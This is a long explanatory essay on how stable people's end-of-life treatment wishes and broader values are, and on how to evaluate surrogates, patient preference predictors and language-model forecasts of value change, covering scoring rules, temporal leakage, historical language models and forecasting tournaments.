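The newer review counted everyone who changed an answer at least once, so its figures depend on how often researchers asked. Suppose that nobody's wishes ever change, but that on any occasion each person has a 15% chance of giving an answer that isn't their usual one. With two interviews, 26% of people will appear to have changed. With seven, the largest number in the review, the share is

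$$1 - 0.85^7 - 0.15^7 \approx 68\%.$$

In this example, each extra interview adds between 8 and 9 percentage points on average. Among the better studies in the review, each extra interview was associated with an increase of 7 points, while the length of the study made no clear difference. This looks more like fluctuation than a steady drift away from earlier wishes, although the comparison included only 15 studies. Some of the fluctuation may be real. Murali and colleagues mention a study in which researchers asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotions.

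Wishes also shift after a hospital stay. Researchers interviewed 401 people over 65 three times, a year apart, about four life-sustaining treatments in four imagined illnesses. They interviewed 88 of them an extra time, about two weeks after they came home from a hospital stay of more than 48 hours. These 88 people wanted treatment less than they had before the stay, but their wishes had almost returned to the earlier level by the next annual interview. The drop was larger for artificial feeding and for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which tries to restart the heart, than for less invasive treatments.

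Annual interviews alone would have missed this drop. Someone who signed a directive during those weeks might have refused a treatment they would have accepted both before and a few months later. But a person who has just been in hospital is closer to the situation a directive covers, so the temporary answer isn't necessarily wrong.

People even change their minds about whether a condition is worse than death. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a US government summary of research by Lisa Lockhart, Peter Ditto and colleagues, covers four severe conditions, including coma and chronic uncontrolled pain. Between a quarter and a third of the people who first rated these conditions worse than death later rated them better than death. Judgments were less stable when the interviews were further apart, which is hard to explain by random inconsistency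 alone.

### Who changes, and do they notice?

In the 2014 review, healthier older people had less stable wishes than seriously ill patients, and requests for treatment were less stable than refusals. People with less education also changed their wishes more. Nine of the 24 articles examined changes in health but found no consistent link with changes in preferences.

The newer review found no link between changes in preference and age or gender in any of the studies that tested for one. In several studies, patients who were distressed or misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences. In one study, patients who had no clear preference at the start about where to die were the most likely to change, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely. Most evidence on older people comes from white adults living at home in North America or Europe, according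 to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a 2025 review, so these patterns may not hold for other groups.

The two reviews also differ on whether planning makes wishes more stable. Auriemma and colleagues found more stability among people who had done advance care planning, in which patients discuss and often record their wishes. But people with firm views may be more likely to plan. Murali and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which a planning programme made no significant difference to how often preferences changed. These trials are better evidence about the effect of planning.

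People often don't notice that their treatment wishes have changed. In 2008, Stefanie Sharman, Ditto and colleagues reported that older adults who had changed a treatment decision over about a year usually remembered their earlier decision as matching their new one. People who don't know that their wishes have changed have no reason to update their advance directives.

This could help explain why advance directives seem more stable than people's wishes. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used surveys of 5,646 older Americans from 2012 to 2018. About 700 of them (12%) changed their answer about whether their living will, a kind of advance directive, included a request to limit treatment. But a single yes-or-no question leaves less room for change than a set of detailed scenarios, so the comparison is rough.

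### How well do relatives predict a patient's wishes?

Many people never write a directive, and no directive covers every situation. When no directive applies, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who decides for the patient. In most American states, the surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, on how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Patients said what they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates independently predicted their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that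 doctors did worse than surrogates.

Talking about treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy in that review either, though some small studies have found higher accuracy after such discussions. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with much higher accuracy, and another of 60 pairs in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss their values. Across the studies of imagined cognitive impairment that it covers, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

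Surrogates can predict a high percentage of choices correctly while knowing little about what the individual patient wants. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013) asked 200 patients and their surrogates about four choices after a stroke. Surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 76.5% of the time. The table compares this with the accuracy of a rule that predicts the majority's answer for everyone, which I calculated from the published counts.

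| Choice offered to the patient | Surrogates correct | Majority rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard randomised trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Adaptive randomised trial or the drug | 49% | 58% |

The rule did better every time, although it used no information about individual patients. It has an unfair advantage because it takes the majority answer from the same data, but most people could have guessed that answer for the first two choices. The paper also reports kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

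Surrogates' own values are one source of error. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, October 2026) describes a study in which surrogates' values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence what they recommended for patients with the condition.

### Can a model predict better?

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule against surrogates. It predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

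Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a detailed proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how a large survey would record people's age, religion, education, health, values and relevant experiences, and the treatments they would choose in imagined situations. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a similar patient is to want a given treatment.

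Critics objected that such a prediction rests on what other people want and not on the patient's own reasons. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed fine-tuning a language model for each patient, which means training an existing model further on text by or about that person. This text could include:

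- emails, social media posts and health records;
- answers to questions about treatment, given while the patient could still decide;
- choices in games or experiments that force trade-offs between values;
- what relatives say about the patient.

The model would predict which treatments the patient would want and how they would want others to make the decision, for example whether their family should take part. It would also estimate how strong and how certain these preferences are. The estimate of certainty matters because a language model can sound equally confident with or without good evidence.

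Starke and colleagues presented a first machine-learning predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They trained three models on answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing, rather than fine-tuning a language model for each patient. One model used demographic data, one used data that health records are likely to contain, and one added more information about the individual's preferences. All three predicted whether a person would want CPR better than the person's partner did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

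Predicting choices better than partners do is useful, but the stroke study suggests that this is a low standard. A fairer test would also compare the models with the majority rule, which predicts the most common choice for everyone. If 65% of participants wanted CPR, for example, the rule would be right 65% of the time, and the best model would improve on it by less than six percentage points.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their personalised version. It is therefore not yet known whether a patient's emails improve predictions about treatment.

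### What do these predictions get scored against?

The surrogate studies and the Swiss study used the same kind of ground truth, a person's answer about a situation they were not in. A score of 70.6% therefore measures how well a model predicts what people say about a future cardiac arrest, not what they would want when their heart stops.

Patients' stated preferences can differ from their choices. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (2020) describes a woman in her late seventies who consistently wanted to avoid hospital but had gone in earlier because she was in so much pain. A model that predicted "no hospital" would have matched her stated preference at every interview but been wrong about what she chose.

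The condition people have in mind also affects their answers. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* (2020) found that most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as CPR in their present health, but fewer would accept them when they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others. Some people who later become dependent may adapt and want more treatment than they had expected.

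Errors in the stand-in add to the predictor's own errors. Suppose that a model predicts people's hypothetical answers correctly 70% of the time, and that those answers match their wishes in the real situation 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, a yes-or-no prediction will match the real wish in

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$$

of cases. The second term covers cases where the two errors cancel out. Even a model that predicted every hypothetical answer perfectly would be right about only 80% of real wishes.

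Nobody can measure the 80% directly, because patients who need someone else to decide can't report what they would choose. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers would make predictions from older data, then compare those predictions with what patients say shortly before losing this ability and, if they recover it, afterwards.

Asking people after they recover has a serious weakness because only survivors can answer. If doctors follow a correct prediction that a patient would refuse treatment, the patient will often die and never confirm it. Predictions in favour of treatment will be much easier to check. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (2025) reports that a researcher at the University of Washington faces this limit in a project to test AI models on hospital data. He eventually aims to predict preferences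 correctly about two-thirds of the time, which is close to the average for surrogates.

Recovered patients' preferences may also have changed. Someone who is glad doctors kept her alive may sincerely approve of a treatment she would have refused a week before her illness. Her approval is good evidence of what she wants now, but weaker evidence of what she wanted then.

### Which wish counts when a patient has dementia?

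In the hardest cases, the patient's present wish conflicts with an earlier one. A standard example is Margo, a woman with dementia who seems to enjoy her life. Suppose that years ago, while she was fully able to decide, she signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. She now has pneumonia and says she wants to be treated.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that respecting Margo's autonomy means following her directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as pleasure and freedom from pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer make that broader judgment about her own life. Her directive records the judgment she made when she still could. Dworkin accepted that others might have good reasons to treat her anyway,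 but he thought that doing so would violate her autonomy.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should give weight to the patient's current interests. People who write directives often know little about what living with dementia will be like, and they may no longer be able to revise them by the time they find out. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives an overall shape. In her view, if Margo enjoys her days and treatment would not burden her much, her present interests are a strong reason to treat her.

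Suppose a predictor reads Margo's old letters and concludes that she would refuse antibiotics. For Dworkin, this prediction is correct if it matches the convictions she held when she could still form them, even if she now asks for treatment. Dresser would judge a recommendation based on it by how Margo is now, including what she enjoys, what distresses her and what she asks for. By that standard, the predictor could describe the earlier Margo perfectly and still give the wrong answer. Her present words would not be enough on their own either, because a patient may refuse an injection that would relieve her pain.

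More data from Margo's past could improve the prediction by Dworkin's standard, but by Dresser's it would help only as evidence of what is good for her now. Earp and colleagues aim to predict the preferences patients held when they were last autonomous, which is close to Dworkin's target. They add that a patient's current attitudes may also deserve consideration in their own right. A developer who scores a predictor only on answers people gave while healthy adopts the same target, even if unintentionally.

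## How could a forecast of future values be tested?

Suppose a company wants its AI assistant to rely on a value model for five years. Among other things, the model predicts which users will change their minds about whether security matters more to them than self-direction. The company can ask the users again in five years, but it will learn little from their answers unless it plans the test in advance.

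### What to settle before the answers come in

The company should write down what will make a prediction correct: the exact question, who will answer it, when, and how large a difference will count as a change. If it sees the answers before deciding whether a one-point move counts, it can pick the definition that makes its model look best. In a case like Margo's, it would also have to say whether her earlier or her present wishes count.

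A test also needs simple forecasts to compare the model with, starting with the no-change baseline. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared people's average answers to 44 questions that a survey asked in both 2025 and 2026. The questions kept almost the same order from highest average to lowest, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A language model reached 0.71 when it predicted the averages for a different set of questions, which were new in 2026. A model could score well above 0.71 and still do worse than a forecast that repeats last year's results.

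Real change can also occur despite a correlation of 0.98. On a scale from 0 to 1, average worry about paying for food fell from 0.35 to 0.23 between the two surveys, and a forecaster who assumed no change would have missed the drop. The company should therefore score how well its model predicts changes as well as answers.

For a population, a simple trend is another useful baseline. Suppose 40% of a country's adults ranked self-direction as their top value in 2010 and 46% did in 2020. The no-change forecast for 2030 is 46%, and a straight line gives 52%. If the result is 50%, a sophisticated model that predicted 47% was more accurate than the no-change forecast but less accurate than the straight line. For one user with several past answers, the average of those answers can serve as the second baseline.

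The company also has to allow for noise in the later answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that when people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, their answers moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. Suppose 10% of the company's users appear to switch sides over five years, and their answers are equally noisy. Then only about 2% of users have actually switched, and noise accounts for about eight in ten of the apparent switches.

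A model could find many of these apparent switchers by picking people whose first answer was close to the midpoint, without predicting any change in values. To check for this, the company could question some users again after two weeks. If the model predicts who switches in two weeks as well as it predicts who switches in five years, it is probably predicting noise. Simulated users could not safely replace real ones. With one language model, simulated users switched sides 15% to 18% of the time under the standard methods in the same paper, and 7.4% of the time under the paper's own method.

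Finally, the test should last as long as the company plans to rely on the forecast. When values change slowly, a forecast of no change can be nearly right after one year but poor after five. The test should also include users whose values the assistant has not influenced.

### Why accuracy can hide whether a model predicted change

Suppose that 10 of 100 users switch their answer. A forecast that nobody will switch is right about the other 90, so it is 90% accurate. A model that predicts which 10 users will switch, and is right about 5 of them, is also 90% accurate, because it misses 5 users who switch and wrongly predicts that 5 others will. But it finds half of the users who switched, whereas choosing 10 users at random would find only one on average.

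A better score would let the model express how sure it is. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

$$(p-y)^2,$$

where p is the predicted probability that something will happen, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better.

This score rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that a user has a 10% chance of switching, and says so, can expect a score of

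$$0.1 \times (0.1-1)^2 + 0.9 \times (0.1-0)^2 = 0.09.$$

If she says 0% instead, her expected score is 0.10, and if she says 30%, it is 0.13. Her expected score is lowest, and so best, when she gives the probability she really believes.

The table applies the score to the 100 users. The last row shows the model that named ten people, but with probabilities that match how often people in each group switched. It gives the ten people it named a 50% chance of switching, because 5 of them did, and the other 90 a 5.6% chance, because 5 of them did.

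| Forecast | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for everyone | 90% | 0.100 |
| 10% for everyone | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% for the ten named people, 0% for the rest | 90% | 0.100 |
| 50% for the ten named people, 5.6% for the rest | 90% | 0.072 |

(Accuracy here treats a probability of 50% or more as a prediction that the person will switch.)

Accuracy is the same in all four rows, but the Brier score distinguishes the model with sensible probabilities from the others. It does not distinguish the overconfident version of the model from the forecast that nobody will switch, so the company should also report how many switchers the model found. The company would have to set the probabilities using earlier data, not the results being predicted.

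Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. If an event happens to 10% of users, a forecast of 10% for every user is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one user from another. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, make the same point with an imaginary papal election. Giving each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, but a forecaster who correctly identifies a few front-runners is more useful.

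An average Brier score also gives little weight to rare changes. In another of their examples, half of the questions concern events with a 50% chance and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% events scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better on the 50% events scores about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. If lasting changes in values are rare, the company should score questions about them separately and compare each group of questions with its own baseline.

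### Forty countries may count as two

A good score is weak evidence that a model can predict values if it comes from one lucky guess. Suppose researchers test a model on 40 countries, the number Daryani and colleagues traced. If most of these countries became more secular for the same reasons, a model that correctly guessed the shared trend would score well on most of them.

A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative about a model's average error:

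$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Here n is the number of countries and r is the correlation between the model's errors in any two of them. With n = 40 and r = 0.5, the 40 countries provide about as much evidence as two independent cases (40/20.5). Adding more countries hardly helps, because the result cannot exceed 1/r, which is two here. Individuals in one country also share influences such as recessions and wars, so a survey of thousands of people has a similar problem.

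Shared trends also reward overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who has to answer many questions about politics in the year after an American presidential election. The most honest approach is to allow for either candidate winning, but a forecaster who wants to top a ranking can do better by treating one candidate's victory as certain in every answer. If many developers test models that make different bets of this kind, the top-ranked model may just have been lucky.

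One recommendation is to test forecasters over several separate periods. This is difficult for values because surveys that run from about 1999 to 2023 contain only two separate ten-year periods. A model that guessed the direction of a worldwide trend by tossing a coin would be right in both periods a quarter of the time.

### Can a model forecast an outcome it has already read about?

The cleanest test is to record forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. A backtest is faster because it uses past periods whose outcomes are known but hidden from the method. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) does something similar with a Dutch panel study. It gives language models people's answers from before 2023 and has them predict the same people's later answers. However, the earlier and later answers come from different groups of questionnaires, so success would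 show that a model can infer one opinion from others, but not that it can predict a change of mind.

Hiding the later answers isn't enough if the model has already learned the outcome elsewhere, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, a language model trained on today's internet has been trained on text about how attitudes to gay marriage changed after 1990. If it is asked to predict that change from the viewpoint of 1990, it may only be repeating information from its training data.

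Telling the model to ignore everything after 1990 does not solve the problem. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models can't reliably judge which parts of their knowledge come from after a given date. Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, but these dates are not exact either. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o that had an official cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing about later events. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. (They note that it might have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit in October.)

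A small amount of leakage can improve a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information moves a forecast part of the way toward the true outcome. If it moves a fraction w of the way, the forecaster's Brier score falls by a share of

$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w).$$

Suppose a model without leakage would give a 40% chance to a change that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by 75%, to 0.09. Leakage improves the score most for outcomes the model would otherwise have given a low probability, and those outcomes matter most in a test of value change.

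Researchers often check whether outcomes leaked into a model's training data by comparing its scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can give false alarms. They scored five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came after their cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model's training data is more informative about the period just after its cutoff than about a year later, so its forecasts get worse with time even without leakage.

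One suggested test for memorisation is to look for a sudden jump in a model's errors at its training cutoff, because useful background knowledge should fade gradually but memorised outcomes should stop abruptly. Another is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the test period. The first test would be hard to use for values, since major surveys are years apart, so few results will fall close to any one cutoff.

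The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Researchers who design a backtest today may pick attitudes famous for having changed, and a model that always predicts change would then score well. Paleka and colleagues found a similar bias in forecasting questions written from news articles, because news mostly covers things that happened. A fair backtest would use every suitable question from the earlier survey, including those whose results hardly changed.

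### Models trained only on old text

Another way to avoid leakage is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on texts dated 1700 to 1913.

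Old documents can contain newer text, such as a modern introduction, a footnote or a library stamp. Both teams filtered their collections for such material, but some leaked through. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter model has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a long-running publication. Their filter had used the year the series began, which let later volumes through.

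Turning these models into chatbots also risks introducing modern influences, because developers usually do this with examples written or judged by modern models. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits. Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach with TypewriterLM, building its training answers from old documents and allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

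To measure leakage, they asked several historical models about events before and after their cutoffs. The table shows how often each model gave both the correct year and correct details beyond those in the question. The figures are for the conversational version of talkie-1930 and the version of TypewriterLM trained on the larger set of examples.

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
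|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The low scores on later events offer only limited reassurance, because TypewriterLM also failed to recall most events from its own period. Its training data could have included a good deal about later events without enabling it to answer questions about them. Under a looser standard that did not require the year, the models answered 0.9% and 0.6% of the questions about later events correctly.

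A model can have an unfair advantage in forecasting values without memorizing a specific event. A few essays from the 1960s in a supposedly pre-1913 collection could teach it something about later views on race or women's work. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that leaked social values would be hard to detect with their tests.

### Do these models represent their own period well?

Even a model with no leakage would be a poor starting point for a forecast if it misrepresented its own time. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions to test how well language models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. One question asks for the likely view of an Indian nationalist historian, writing in 1922, on a British official's role in Indian education. The reference answers come from texts of the period.

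Underwood and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to authentic answers relative to false or anachronistic ones. The basic version of talkie-1930 did best, with a Brier score of 0.157, compared with 0.163 for a model of the same design trained on the modern web. The ranking changed when the models had to write their own answers. On questions that required longer passages or dialogue, the conversational version of talkie-1930 scored 32.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and its newer GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. Authentic answers from the period would average 90 on the same scale.

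The models that write most convincingly about the past were also trained on text about what happened next, which is a problem for backtests. Even these models tend to exaggerate the past, for example by making female characters too pious. Part of talkie's low score is probably due to its small size and limited ability to follow instructions rather than a lack of knowledge about its period. Larger historical models may therefore do better, but Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested is fully convincing yet.

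### What ProgressGym tests

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attempts to use history to test AI alignment. Its developers worried that AI systems trained on present values could reinforce them and cause value lock-in. They collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and trained a pair of language models on each century's texts, for nine centuries, to represent the people of that time. They then summarized each model's answers to thousands of questions about morality and worldviews as a profile of 19 numbers.

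ProgressGym has three tests. PG-Follow measures whether an AI system keeps up as value profiles change from century to century. PG-Predict also gives credit for matching the profiles of later centuries. PG-Coevolve adds the AI system's influence on the simulated people.

Qiu and colleagues compared systems that only learned each century's preferences with systems that also projected past changes forward. The best PG-Predict score, 31.7 out of 45, went to a system that made no projection. With the same training method, the best scores for the two kinds of projection were 31.3 and 30.1. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, projection did better (29.5 against 23.3), but this may be because some of the other systems broke down during repeated training. Qiu and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory.

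A high score would not show that a system can forecast human values, because the outcomes come from other language models. The developers made their historical models by further training Meta's Llama 3 on old text, but Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. They also used a modern language model to clean the documents and translate older English into modern English. When they asked the thirteenth-century model about God and the king, it described what people believe "in many monarchies", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval writer. The developers report that the models can reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

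Human history supplies only one sequence of events against which to test forecasts. Nine centuries give eight transitions from one century to the next, and the texts that record them are almost entirely in English. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model trained on Classical Chinese texts, shows that researchers can build historical models in other languages, but a second tradition would add only one more, partly separate case.

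Later research has taken up different parts of the project. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies how AI systems and their users may reinforce each other's beliefs. TypewriterLM and talkie-1930 do not start from a modern model, which should reduce leakage. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) uses surveys instead of old texts, and forecasts changes in social groups' values from their past answers.

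### Old writing is not a survey

Even a perfect model of old text would mainly represent the people who wrote and published it. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text. Underwood and colleagues sought out less common perspectives, including books by women and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, but they acknowledge that published writing mostly reflects elite experience. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that talking to a historical model does not establish what people of its time believed.

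Changes in what people published or libraries kept can also look like changes in values. Suppose most of the surviving text from one century is sermons and most from the next is court rulings. If we compared a model trained on each, religion would seem to have become much less important, even if nobody's beliefs had changed. Qiu and colleagues found that religious content peaked in the sixteenth century, which fits the Reformation, but they warn that their mix of sources changes over time.

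In a stronger backtest, researchers could ask a model trained on text from before 1931 to forecast how people would answer surveys decades later. Its forecasts would then be compared with answers from people instead of from another language model. But some of the questions would need an explanation, which could leak part of the answer. Asking about same-sex marriage, for example, would reveal that the idea had become serious enough to include in a survey.

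## How well do experts and language models forecast value change?

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments for social scientists. In May 2020, 86 teams predicted how American society would change over the next twelve months. In November, 120 teams made new forecasts or updated their old ones, using six more months of data.

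### Social scientists against simple rules

The teams could choose among twelve monthly series, which covered life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, attitudes to Asian Americans and African Americans, and the association of careers with men. None of these is a value in Schwartz's sense, though several are attitudes that depend on people's values. Every team received the past figures back to January 2017.

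The researchers compared the teams of scientists with 802 members of the public who saw the same data, and with three simple statistical models. One model predicted the historical average, one was a random walk that started from the latest figure, and one extended a straight line. In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three models on only one of the twelve series, the explicit association of careers with men, and beat the public on four. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the simple models or the public.

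The scientists did better in the second tournament, where they beat all three models on five series, all about racial or gender bias. But their errors on political polarisation were about twice as large as those of the straight-line forecast. Beating all three models is a strict test, because nobody knows in advance which will do best. The scientists beat the average of the three on seven series in the second tournament and three in the first.

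Some teams forecast better than others. Accuracy was higher among teams that:

- had scientific expertise in the subject they were predicting;
- combined several disciplines;
- used simpler models;
- based their predictions on past data.

The teams chose their own methods and subjects, so these links may not be causal. Luck probably also mattered, since only one of the top teams in the first tournament was among the winners of the second.

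The scientists' raw scores make their forecasts look worse than they were. The Forecasting Collaborative divided each team's average error by the average month-to-month change in the past data, so a score above 1 means the errors were larger than a typical monthly change. The scientists' average was above 1 for nine of the twelve series in the first tournament. But errors normally grow as a forecast reaches further ahead. If a series moves up or down at random each month, the best forecast is no change, and its expected error after h months is √h times a typical monthly change. Averaged over twelve months, that forecast would score about 2.4. The simple models predicted the same months as the scientists, so they are a fairer comparison than a score of 1.

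### Intuition about the pandemic

The tournament teams had data to work from, which may have helped them. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, studied less formal predictions, of the kind psychologists give to journalists. In spring 2020 they asked 717 psychological scientists and 394 Americans how much the pandemic would change things in the United States, including traditionalism, individualism, trust in other people and concern about climate change. These four are closer to values than most of the tournament's subjects.

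The researchers checked the predictions against data from six months and a year later. On average, the scientists predicted whether something would rise or fall no better than chance. They were no more accurate than the public, and scientists who considered themselves experts on a subject were no more accurate about it than other scientists.

In the autumn of 2020, another 270 scientists and 411 Americans estimated how the same things had changed since April, and the scientists again did no better than chance. People's impressions of how their society has changed are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the change, even when those people study human behaviour.

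Although hundreds of people made predictions, the researchers could check them against only ten outcomes. Coin tosses would get at least seven of ten directions right 17% of the time, so a test with so few outcomes could easily miss a modest amount of skill. Both studies also covered the first year of the pandemic in one country, when past trends may have been an unusually poor guide. They are good evidence that expertise does not guarantee accurate forecasts over a year, but they provide little evidence about how well experts could predict slow changes over a decade.

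### Has the model already seen the answer?

For language models, the risk of leakage depends on the data. A model may well have learned the national results of the World Values Survey from articles and reports. It probably wasn't trained on one person's answers to a panel study, because those are usually in a research data file. Tests on individuals are therefore closer to real forecasts, although a model trained after the survey may still have learned about events that preceded it.

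In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 35 language models on data from Americans' Changing Lives, a study that has questioned the same adults six times since 1986. They gave each model a person's answers from earlier surveys and asked it to predict that person's answer to a question in 2019. The best model, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time.

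The 65% accuracy is hard to judge because the paper does not report a no-change baseline, meaning how often people repeated their previous answer, from 2011. If 70% of answers stayed the same, copying the old answer would have been more accurate. Many of the questions were also about behaviour or circumstances rather than values. The paper's sample question, for example, asks how often someone talks on the telephone with friends, neighbours or relatives.

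Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power, and that accuracy would never exceed about 77%. They base this on a model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct answers. In their data, accuracy rose by about five points each time the loss fell by 0.36, and the best model had a loss of 0.9. Extending that line to a loss of zero gives

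$$65 + 5 \times \frac{0.9}{0.36} = 77.5\%.$$

If the ceiling comes from extending the straight line to a loss of zero, it can't be a real limit. A model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 100%, so it would always be right. The line must therefore bend before the loss reaches zero. The real limit depends partly on how consistently people answer.

The 35 models were also small by current standards, with at most 70 billion parameters. They were base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Ziems and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to reasoning models or to models that can look things up.

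### How much does a person's history help?

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* tested three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the Dutch panel study. In one task, the models predicted how 500 people answered the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023, on subjects such as politics, religion, health and personality.

With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers. Given the person's age, income, household and other background facts, it matched 50.7%. Given a written profile based on the person's earlier answers to one-off surveys, along with the most relevant of those answers, it matched 53.1%, a gain of 5.3 percentage points over no information. The best result for any model was 53.6%, from Gemini 3 Flash.

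Because the panel repeats its regular questionnaires, many of these people had already answered the same questions before 2023. A no-change baseline would have been easy to calculate, but the main comparison was with a model given no information about the person. The researchers left out rules such as predicting the majority's answer because the majority is not known until people respond. That justifies excluding the majority answer from 2023, but not a person's own answer from 2022.

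The models were better at predicting how answers were spread across the group than at predicting individual answers. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, GPT-5.4's distance from the real distribution fell from 0.53 with no personal information to 0.31 with the fullest information. Individual predictions were worst for questions on which people disagreed a lot and for people who often gave unusual answers. People who move away from the usual view of others like them would probably be hard to predict for the same reason.

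### Predicting groups instead of individuals

The gains look much larger in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, which predicts the most common answer in each of 28 social groups in China and 23 in the United States. One group is American women aged 45 to 59 with higher education and a medium income. The researchers trained models on changes between two waves of the World Values Survey, then used them to predict the next wave, conducted in 2018 in China and 2017 in the United States.

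The table shows scores for three of the models on questions that appeared in all three waves. Scores are out of 100 and include partial credit for near misses on ten-point scales. Models in the first column of scores saw only a description of the group. Models in the other columns also had extra training and saw the group's previous answer, and those in the last column also received an analysis of relevant news events.

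| Model and country | Description only | With previous answer | With previous answer and events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, China | 59.8 | 71.2 | 81.8 |
| GLM4-9B, United States | 54.1 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
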